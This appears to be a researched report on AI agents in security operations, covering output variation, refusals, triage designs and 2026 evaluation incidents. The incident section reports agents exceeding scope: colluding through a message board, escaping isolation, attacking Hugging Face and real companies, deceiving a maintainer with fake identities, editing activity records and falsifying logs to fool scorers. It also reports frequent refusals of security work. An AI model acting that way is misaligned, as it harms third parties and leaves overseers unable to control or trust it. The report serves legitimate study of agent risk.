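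Most providers set the default temperature to 1.0, according to *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), so an agent varies by chance unless its builder changes the setting. Some models don't allow this change, and Rabanser and colleagues had to leave reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at their providers' defaults.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measured this variation by running agents five times on each of 20 questions and counting the different sequences of actions they took. A count of 1.0 means all five runs followed the same sequence.

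| Model | Different sequences at temperature 0.7 | At temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between the two settings, but a low temperature can reduce performance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of them at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at zero. Another model, Devstral-2, did equally well at its usual setting and at zero. A SOC that lowers the temperature to make its agent more consistent therefore needs to check that the agent still catches as many attacks.

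### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

At temperature zero, DeepSWE-preview's score still ranged from 18.2% to 21.4% over the ten runs. Across all the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, scores varied at least as much at zero as at the normal settings.

The main cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

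A provider's server processes requests from many customers together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the server divides up its sums, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main reason almost all such services give varying answers. The answer depends partly on how busy the server is, which the customer cannot see or control.

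The lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

These differences seem to matter most when the model's next token is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise has a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly any on those near 0 or 1. The noise is therefore more likely to change a borderline verdict than a clear one.

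Longer answers also give the noise more chances to change the output. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the scores of two small reasoning models on a short mathematics exam had standard deviations of up to 12.6 percentage points, compared with at most 2.7 for two non-reasoning models of similar size.

Thinking Machines Lab removed this source of variation by changing the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them. All 1,000 answers were then identical, though identical answers can still be wrong. In a speed test with a smaller model, its improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how organisations that run their own models can do something similar with SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.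 Customers of a commercial service depend on what the provider offers, and *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), from November, still lists batching as a source of variation.

### Changed wording and changed tool results

Some differences between runs come from the input. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each of their general assistant and customer service tasks in five ways without changing the meaning. Some models lost much more accuracy than others, and the newest ones generally did only modestly better than older ones.

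Most of the same models lost little accuracy when tools failed at random with a probability of 20%, or when a separate test renamed fields and changed data formats. It is surprising that they coped better with these faults than with rephrased requests, since a failed tool seems like a bigger problem. But the tests covered only some of the changes an agent may meet, and none of the tasks involved security work.

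In security tests, the wording of instructions and the format of data have both affected how agents perform. Jajodia and colleagues found that o3-mini failed to call its tools correctly in SIABENCH until they added an instruction to always run the required functions before responding. In the test on audit logs, GPT-5 mini found half as many persistence mechanisms when it read the same events in a different format.

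Tool results in a SOC also change for ordinary reasons. A search can return more records an hour later because new logs have arrived, and an address with a clean reputation today may have a bad one tomorrow. The agent should take these changes into account. A search that times out is more dangerous if the harness reports it to the agent as an empty result, because the agents in ALERT-BENCH usually dismissed an alert when they found no records.

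An attacker can also change the input on purpose. Logs, emails and files contain text from outsiders, and in an attack called prompt injection, someone plants text there that can change an agent's verdict. Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, so a model that handles renamed fields well may still be easy to mislead. Planted text also differs from random variation because an attacker can reuse text that works.

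### When the provider changes something

An agent's behaviour can change even when nobody in the SOC has modified it. Kassianik and colleagues ran three GPT-5.6 models twice on the BOTS investigation questions, and all three scored 12 to 14 percentage points lower the second time. The cause is unknown, because the account's status had changed between the runs and the provider's systems may have changed too. They conclude that a model's name alone isn't enough to identify what was tested.

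*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open models, whose parameters are public, have performed differently at different providers. Possible reasons include differences in the template that wraps each request and in the precision with which the provider stores the parameters.

Providers may also handle settings in unexpected ways. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports that over 99% of Gemini 3 Pro's runs produced identical actions, even with the temperature set to 0.7. The service did not fully apply the temperature until a second setting was changed, after which the runs varied normally. A team that tested the agent before that change would have greatly overestimated its consistency.

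Sometimes the provider withdraws a model. Jajodia and colleagues could not run Claude 3.5 Sonnet on new tasks because Anthropic had deprecated it in October 2025. A SOC whose model is withdrawn has to move its agent to another model, and its earlier test results no longer apply.

### How a small difference grows

Every token the model writes and every tool result it receives becomes part of the input for its next step, so once two runs differ, they continue from different inputs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs on the same coding task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then used different strategies.

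Suppose an agent investigating a scan for hidden web pages is almost equally likely to search for the requested URL, which finds nothing new, or for the sender's address, which reveals the rest of the scan. It will dismiss the alert in some runs and escalate it in others, and each report will be consistent with the evidence the agent found in that run.

Rabanser and colleagues saw a related pattern in their general tasks, where agents tended to choose the same types of action on every run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they can solve a problem in more ways.

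Repeated success is hard because small error rates compound. An agent that is right on 90% of runs is right on eight runs in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 50 steps without an error 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

Both figures assume that errors are independent, but in practice a mistake in one run or step changes the chance of another. For example, an agent that is always right on 90% of alerts and always wrong on the other 10% would get eight runs in a row right on 90% of alerts, not 43%.

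The coding results lie between these extremes. The table compares them with what independent runs would produce at the same average success rate.

| Agent and outcome over five runs | If runs were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview solves the task every time | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| DeepSWE-preview solves it at least once | 88% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 solves the task every time | 10% | 49.1% |
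| Devstral-2 solves it at least once | 99% | 76.2% |

(DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run in this harness, and Devstral-2 solved 63.5%.)

Each agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Five runs would give mixed results on the remaining tasks, which make up about 37% of the total for DeepSWE-preview and 27% for Devstral-2. Rerunning an agent can change the outcome on these tasks but does little for those it always fails, and this also limits what a majority vote can achieve.

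Steps within a run aren't independent either. An agent that extracts the wrong file will probably answer the next several questions about it wrongly too. At an error rate of 1%, an agent makes an average of one mistake for every two runs of 50 steps. If mistakes came in groups of five, about 90% of runs would be free of errors, rather than 61%, but the bad runs would be much worse. Agents can also recover from some mistakes, for example by correcting a command after an error message, so a single wrong step doesn't always spoil the result.

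### Repeated runs on security tasks

Jajodia and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on the SIABENCH investigations, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed (the number that starts the random choices). Average scores changed little in most categories. Claude was steadier, and GPT-4o varied more on medium and hard cases. The agents didn't always use the same commands for similar questions, and a single wrong command could significantly alter the final result. The researchers chart the spread without giving figures, and three runs of two models from 2024 are weak evidence about current ones.

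An agent's average score can also stay stable while many of its answers change. If it gets ten questions wrong in each of two runs, its score is the same even if it misses a different ten each time. The AWS agent's scores on SIR-Bench varied by only a few points over ten runs, but this doesn't show how many of its verdicts on individual cases changed.

In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM counted the individual verdicts that changed between repeated reviews of the same code. They scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with the same settings. In each scan, a fixed program flagged the same 8,115 places where the code might contain a known type of mistake, and GPT-5 mini then judged whether each one was a real flaw.

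Each scan reported between 125 and 147 possible flaws, so the totals were fairly stable. The flaws themselves were not.

| Reported in | Possible flaws |
|---|---|
| All ten scans | 56 |
| Two to nine scans | 132 |
| One scan only | 55 |

The ten scans together found 243 possible flaws, but a typical scan found only 55% of them. Almost all the differences arose because the model changed its verdict between "flaw" and "false positive", and none were caused by part of the system crashing.

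Yet the model gave the same verdict in all ten scans on 93.1% of the 8,115 places, and switched between the two verdicts on only 6.3%. Most places were easy to dismiss, so the disagreement was concentrated in the few that looked suspicious. Similarly, a triage agent could be almost perfectly consistent over a day's alerts, because most are routine, and still be inconsistent on the ones that matter.

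The model judged about six places at a time, and its verdicts within a batch tended to change together between scans. An agent that receives several related alerts at once might therefore dismiss them all in one run and escalate them all in the next.

The variation affected known vulnerabilities too. The old version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that developers later disclosed and fixed, but only five were among the locations passed to the model. The ten scans together reported four of those five, while a typical scan reported one. The sample is small, but it suggests that a single scan can miss most of the vulnerabilities a model can recognise.

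Wu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 once on the same places. A GPT-5 mini scan contained 78% of GPT-5.5's findings on average, and two GPT-5 mini scans overlapped by 79%. Changing the model therefore made about as much difference as rerunning GPT-5 mini, so someone comparing the models on one run each could mistake chance for a difference in skill.

This evidence comes from one program and mainly one model, and the researchers didn't run the code in this experiment to confirm the flaws. There seems to be no comparable count for SOC alerts, since Tsegai and colleagues ran each of the five common agent designs only once on each alert.

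### When the agent refuses

Refusals can also make an agent's behaviour hard to predict. Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals on the BOTS investigation questions and the Cybench hacking challenges. They recorded a refusal when the model called no tool and either apologised or said it could not help, or when the provider's filter blocked the response.

| Model | Refused investigation attempts (of 93) | Refused hacking attempts (of 117) |
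|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 117 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 106 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 0 |

Refusals were rare on defensive work and very common for some models on offensive work. The offensive figures also matter to defenders, because checking whether a flaw is real often means attacking a copy of the program. The three GPT-5.6 models refused between 9% and 91% of the hacking attempts, even though they come from the same company and generation. Sol solved all 11 attempts it did not refuse, so its low score on the challenges was entirely due to refusals.

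Around 20 July 2026, the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check. They then ran the three models again.

| Model | Hacking challenges solved, before and after | Investigation points earned, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% → 87.2% | 91.4% → 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% → 85.5% | 92.1% → 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% → 72.6% | 83.7% → 71.2% |

Verification probably explains much of Sol's improvement on the hacking challenges, because only refusals had limited its score before. But this was not a controlled experiment. The researchers ran the tests on different dates, and the provider's systems may have changed in between. It is less clear why the investigation scores fell. None of the three models had refused an investigation question before verification, so there were no refusals for it to remove. Some of the drop may be chance, since the test has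 only 31 questions, but all three models' scores fell by similar amounts. An organisation that gets its account verified so that an agent can test for flaws should therefore also retest the agent's investigation work.

Consistent refusals are easier to plan for than occasional ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to investigate the worm-infected machine in SecRespond on every attempt, so a SOC that had tried such a case would know to use another model. Fable 5's five refusals in 93 attempts are harder to discover in advance. If refusals occurred independently at that rate, a SOC that tried 20 questions would have about a one in three chance of seeing no refusals.

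### A refusal in the middle of an incident

A refusal is most harmful when the agent has already begun to act. Suppose an agent is responding to ransomware and has disabled the stolen account. It then needs to examine the malware to learn which other machines are infected, but the provider's filter blocks the request. The attacker can no longer use that account but may still control other machines.

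An analyst then has to take over, and first needs to find out what the agent has read, which of its conclusions have evidence behind them, and what it has already changed. This takes time the SOC may not have. In the Illinois case, the attacker downloaded three files to the server two minutes after getting in. Resending or rewording the request may work, but nobody can count on that during an attack.

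Refusals may also be more likely in a real attack than on a harmless alert, because the evidence contains malicious code, stolen passwords and attack commands, much of which looks like the material providers' filters are meant to block. In the study of refused defensive requests, models refused about a third of requests for malware analysis.

The harness determines what happens after the agent refuses a task. If it sends every unfinished case to a person, the refusal delays the case. If it treats a missing verdict as "nothing found", it closes the alert, and the SOC dismisses a possible attack that neither the agent nor an analyst has judged.

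## When have agents exceeded their instructions on security tasks?

In 2026, agents running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their instructions during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of real organisations. The best-documented cases all come from tests of how well agents can attack systems, with the usual safeguards switched off, and none involves an agent defending a network. They still matter to a SOC because it may use the same models, give them similar tools and leave them unsupervised for long periods.

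### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI ran the test on tens of thousands of agents, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and prevent them from communicating with each other. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw in each target.

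*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that, from 8 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

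OpenAI lists the damage in its own technical report, also from August. The agents ran their own code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a customer's account on another service and broke into a third party's application hosted by the cloud company Modal. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

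OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a previous ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to the test and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. Staff closed the flaw the agents had used and resumed testing two days later.

OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July, when a tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's systems, and connected that activity to the intrusion the next day.

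Most of the agents on the message board seem to have had tasks they could not complete. The 198 tasks (22% of 898) that no model has ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that an even larger share of all tasks, 30–40%, cannot be solved using the specified flaw. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so some impossible tasks may have counted as solved.

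The attack also looks pointless because OpenAI had never put in place a check on how the agents obtained their flags. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag for any task. They did not rely on this method because they expected the scorer to read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Much of what they did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn about or deceive the check they expected.

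### Three breaches that nobody noticed

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

The agents had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target in environments run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic's prompt described the environments as simulations without internet access, but the agents did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt did not limit where the agents could look for the flag.

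| Model | What it did | Who was affected | Its reaction to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional one | The company, whose credentials and several hundred rows of production data it reached | Recognised that the system was real in every run, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package on a public registry | 15 systems that ran the package, including one at a security company whose systems the agent then entered | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
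| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | That company | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided the environment was staged, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When real scanners installed the package, the model assumed they were part of the exercise.

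The earliest of these runs dates from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

### Fake identities and a real maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had not told the agents to avoid other uses of the internet or deceiving people.

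In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer recognised the danger and refused the code.

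The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers from a test system and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that several attempts nearly succeeded and that vigilant people, not a technical barrier, stopped them.

### How often it happens

The published counts give very different rates for the July cases.

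| Test | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | Tens of thousands | About 700 (attack on Hugging Face only) | At most about 3.5% |
| Anthropic's review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

(The ExploitGym rate assumes at least 20,000 agents, since OpenAI withheld the exact number.)

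AISI's overall rate of 8.2% is about 1,900 times Anthropic's. AISI deliberately left internet access open and counted every unsanctioned action, including failed ones. Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, and many of the runs it reviewed may have had no working connection. Anthropic's rate is therefore little evidence of how Claude behaves when it can reach the internet.

AISI's rates for single models are also rough. The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, but they were not, because one agent left messages and accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. The five other models took no such actions, but with only 44 runs in total, their true rate could still be as high as 7%.

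Contact with other agents seems to have mattered even more in ExploitGym. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. The overall rate was low mostly because few agents found the board.

It is unclear whether newer models are safer. Anthropic suggests that its more advanced models responded better, because only the newest of the three stopped. But that comparison rests on six runs in three different situations, and Anthropic says it would need more testing to be confident.

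Beyond these tests, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. We can't calculate a rate from this count without the total number of runs. The closest figure for live use comes from Illumio's survey, in which a quarter of respondents reported an unapproved action by an agent, but this doesn't show how often such actions occur per run.

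### Faulty tests and missing instructions

The test was flawed in all three July cases. Irregular's environments had an internet connection they should not have had, and ExploitGym contained impossible tasks. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended scope.

These faults explain why agents looked for another way to finish, but not everything they did next. AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI's agents also had to break out of their isolation, whereas Anthropic's used a connection that was already open.

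Unclear instructions are a good explanation for much of what happened in Anthropic's tests. A model told to attack, and told that everything around it is a simulation, has some reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The explanation is weaker for AISI's worst case, because few people would need to be told not to invent identities and deceive a stranger.

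In ExploitGym, the rule was explicit and agents restated it correctly, so unclear instructions do not explain why they exceeded it. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", referring to Hugging Face's infrastructure. However, the agents received requests and assignments from each other on a message board, and may have treated these as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes this led them to cooperate through improvised channels too.

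### Pursuit of a score

The ExploitGym agents were plainly trying to pass the test by any means available, and OpenAI found signs that training had encouraged this. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to copy it and was rewarded for the result. In one of the research model's training runs, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on.

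OpenAI describes the agents as looking to Hugging Face for solutions to their tasks, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. The investigators had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When made to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

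The two motives overlap heavily, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the classifications closely. Their account is still more convincing, because many agents already believed that their task had no solution to steal. Under either account, the agents were trying to pass without doing the task.

The agents' behaviour can't be fully explained by a desire to improve their own scores. Some deliberately risked failing their own task to run experiments that could only help others, although several of them believed they had already lost their chance of passing. Of the 100 agents, 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

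### Limits the agents had understood

An agent that knowingly exceeds its limits is a harder problem than one that misunderstands them and needs clearer instructions. Early accounts of the Hugging Face attack suggested a misunderstanding. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models may not have considered the work cheating. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

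Wijk and colleagues later read the agents' reasoning and found that many knew they were outside their task. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." They searched only 10 to 30 records for such awareness, so they can show that it was common but not what share of the 700 had it.

A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. But in about 1,300 records, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

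The evidence from the other tests is more mixed. AISI can't yet say when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic describes its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the test was more at fault than the model's conduct. That description fits the internal model, which stopped, and partly fits Mythos 5, which misjudged where it was.

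It fits Opus 4.7 less well, since that model recognised the real system in all four runs and kept going. Anthropic attributes this to the model assuming that the real company was part of the challenge, but reports this reasoning for only two of the four runs in one passage and for all four in another.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is more direct about the models' conduct, calling their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Its technical report still treats the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

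Wijk and colleagues could not test that claim. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, none of which covered whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Anthropic's account had received even less outside scrutiny when it appeared, because the company was still arranging a review with METR.

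Most of these incidents therefore began because the tests were faulty, and the agents persisted because they were trying to pass. The concern that agents disregard instructions remains, because the ExploitGym agents and Opus 4.7 had enough information to stop.

### What carries over to defensive work

Unlike the agents in the incident, a SOC's agent isn't told to break into anything, usually runs with the provider's filters on, and doesn't share a network with tens of thousands of other agents. OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary experiments, the harness and standing instructions it gives customers with its coding product cut its models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the original level. OpenAI made this measurement itself after the incident, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

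The incidents described here and the defensive tests covered earlier often involved the same models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, for example, took part in incidents and were among the strongest in the defensive tests. Investigating or repairing a machine can require a command line, internet access and administrator rights, which are enough to do damage elsewhere. Some organisations get their accounts verified so that the provider's filters block less security work, which brings their conditions closer to those of the tests.

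Impossible tasks are also common in a SOC. Suppose an agent has to work out how an attacker got in, but the logs from that day no longer exist. It should report that it can't tell. If its harness keeps rejecting reports that don't name a cause, the agent has a reason to look for one outside its authorised scope. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, so a long unsupervised investigation may carry more risk than a short one.

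Mythos 5's mistake about its surroundings could also happen in a SOC, where live logs will often carry dates later than anything in the model's training data. An agent that mistakes a real network for an exercise may be less careful with it, whether it is attacking or defending.

An organisation also can't assume that an agent's record of its own actions is accurate. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified some of the commands or results. These were small tests that were easy to spot, and the falsification was aimed mainly at the automatic scorer, not people. But an analyst who relied on such a record to check an agent's work would also be misled. What an agent can access, and whether it can alter its logs, depends largely on its permissions.

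The investigation itself was the closest case to defensive use. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of the records because there were too many for three people to read. They report that it made errors and showed poor judgement. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. They did not notice it lying, but doubt they would have caught it if it had.

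A third examined a case in which an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless description. Its summary did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had another agent review the case, and that agent suggested the first summary might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

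## Which remedies reduce errors, and by how much?

The largest measured improvement comes from AIDA, a triage design that cut missed attacks on ALERT-BENCH from 40.4% to 3.1%. Better instructions seem to explain most of that gain. Giving an agent its questions one at a time also helps, and improved GPT-5's results by 11 to 15 percentage points in one test. Restricting what an agent may do limits the damage from its mistakes but doesn't make them rarer. National cyber agencies recommend such restrictions, but there is little experimental evidence on how well they work.

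### A proposal, a challenge and a decision

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA around the failures they had seen in five common designs. Those agents often dismissed attacks after empty searches, and reviewing their own verdicts made them less accurate. AIDA divides the work among three agents and an ordinary program:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. The program runs them and adds each result to a shared record that the agents can't overwrite. The record distinguishes a search that failed from one that ran but matched nothing.
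2. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the entries that support it.
3. The Adversary sees the alert, the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for unsupported claims, contradicting evidence and missing information that could change the verdict. It may also agree.
4. The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence. It needs concrete signs of an attack to escalate. To dismiss, it needs a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation. If something important is missing, it can order another round, up to a total of three.

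One alert was for a successful login to a mail server. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account within three minutes, concluded that a script was probably responsible, and proposed, with 95% confidence, escalating the alert. The Adversary pointed out that no logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert as harmless.

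With GPT-4.1, AIDA caught 218 of the 225 attacks and made 12 false escalations (counts calculated from the published rates). It sent 18.4% of the alerts to analysts, close to the 18.0% that were attacks, so little of the analysts' work was wasted. On a day with 10,000 alerts and 20 attacks, the same rates would give about 19 attacks caught and 117 false escalations. The AWS agent would catch about as many attacks but make 2,655 false escalations.

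AIDA used about 33,900 tokens per alert, which cost 11 cents and took 13 seconds. Direct-Prompt, the best of the common designs, cost 1.6 cents per alert. At 10,000 alerts a day, AIDA would cost about $1,090 a day and Direct-Prompt about $160. Chain-of-Verification cost nearly as much as AIDA but missed 70% of the attacks, so higher spending does not explain AIDA's improvement.

### What produced the improvement

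The challenge and the judgement did not reduce the number of missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 alerts, each time dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. The Strategist alone had therefore caught the same 218 attacks. The Judge never ordered a second round, so this run doesn't show whether demanding more evidence helps.

The later steps cut false escalations from 43 to 12. On a day with 10,000 alerts, that would save about 300 ten-minute checks, or 50 hours of work, for roughly $870 in extra model use.

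Tsegai and colleagues also removed agents from the design and tested what remained on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attacks.

| Agents used | Attacks caught (of 54) | False escalations (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, with the Adversary deciding | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

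The differences in attacks caught could easily be due to chance. The clearest result is that false escalations rose from one to nine when the critic had the final say, so it should not have it. The Adversary may not add anything, because the Strategist and Judge did about as well without it, at less than half the cost.

The Strategist alone works much like ReAct, which also makes up to five searches but missed more than half the attacks. The main difference seems to be the instructions, although the program also tidies the search results. The instructions stress the consequences of missing an attack and direct the agent to try other searches if the first ones return little. AIDA made an average of 4.8 tool calls before a dismissal and 2.3 before an escalation. Only 10 of its 225 attack investigations included an empty search, compared with 97 to 208 for the common designs.

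Rewriting the instructions is therefore probably the remedy that needs the fewest extra tokens, since the Strategist alone uses only a third more than Direct-Prompt. Running a common design with the new instructions would have settled this, but Tsegai and colleagues don't report doing so.

The 3.1% is probably too optimistic for other networks. The researchers designed AIDA after studying failures on the same 1,247 alerts. They refined its instructions on 170 separate alerts, but these came from the same four-day recording. The instructions give specific advice about scans, which produced 223 of the 225 attack alerts. AIDA also missed all three alerts from scans for network services and one of the two alerts in which the attacker gained administrator rights.

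A second recording is a fairer test because the researchers kept the instructions unchanged. In this attack, the intruder also uploaded a malicious program, cracked passwords and stole data. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated two of 317 harmless ones. With only 20 attack alerts, its true recall could be as low as about 75%. The researchers give no results for the common designs on this recording, so the size of the improvement there is unknown.

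Whether further rounds help depends on the model. With GPT-OSS 120B, the extra rounds ordered by the Judge corrected seven wrong verdicts and made no correct verdicts wrong. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they corrected 18 but made 33 correct verdicts wrong.

### Breaking an investigation into steps

Jajodia and colleagues tested three features of their SIABENCH agent by removing each in turn: giving the agent one question at a time, having a language model summarise the output of its tools, and having the agent write out its reasoning before each action. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added, as a range over four types of case.

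| Feature | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question at a time | 13 to 24 | 15 to 24 | 11 to 15 |
| Summarised tool output | 13 to 32 | 15 to 35 | −1.5 to 11 |
| Reasoning before each action | 14 to 34 | 15 to 28 | No significant difference |

Summaries helped the older models mainly because long tool output exceeded the limit on how much text they could process. Without summaries, GPT-4o hit this limit in 11 of the 25 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7. GPT-5 can process about three times as much text and never hit its limit. Summaries still improved its results on network recordings and memory copies, which produce long output, but made almost no difference on emails and short pieces of code.

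Jajodia and colleagues conclude that newer models may need less of this support. A SOC that changes its model should therefore test whether each feature is still worth keeping. Asking one question at a time still helps GPT-5, but in a live investigation someone first has to work out which questions to ask.

*Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* tests a fixed procedure instead. The model identifies the attacker, works out what the attacker did, ranks the threat and proposes a response. At each stage it uses predefined operations, such as extracting names and addresses or looking up security advisories. The tasks use threat reports and vulnerability databases, not live systems. The table gives GPT-5.1's scores out of 100.

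| Task | Best free-form prompt | Fixed procedure | Fixed procedure without document lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend response steps | 90.5 | 92.7 | 61.9 |
| Adjust security controls | 86.9 | 91.0 | 71.8 |
| Write a patch | 77.6 | 88.7 | 58.0 |
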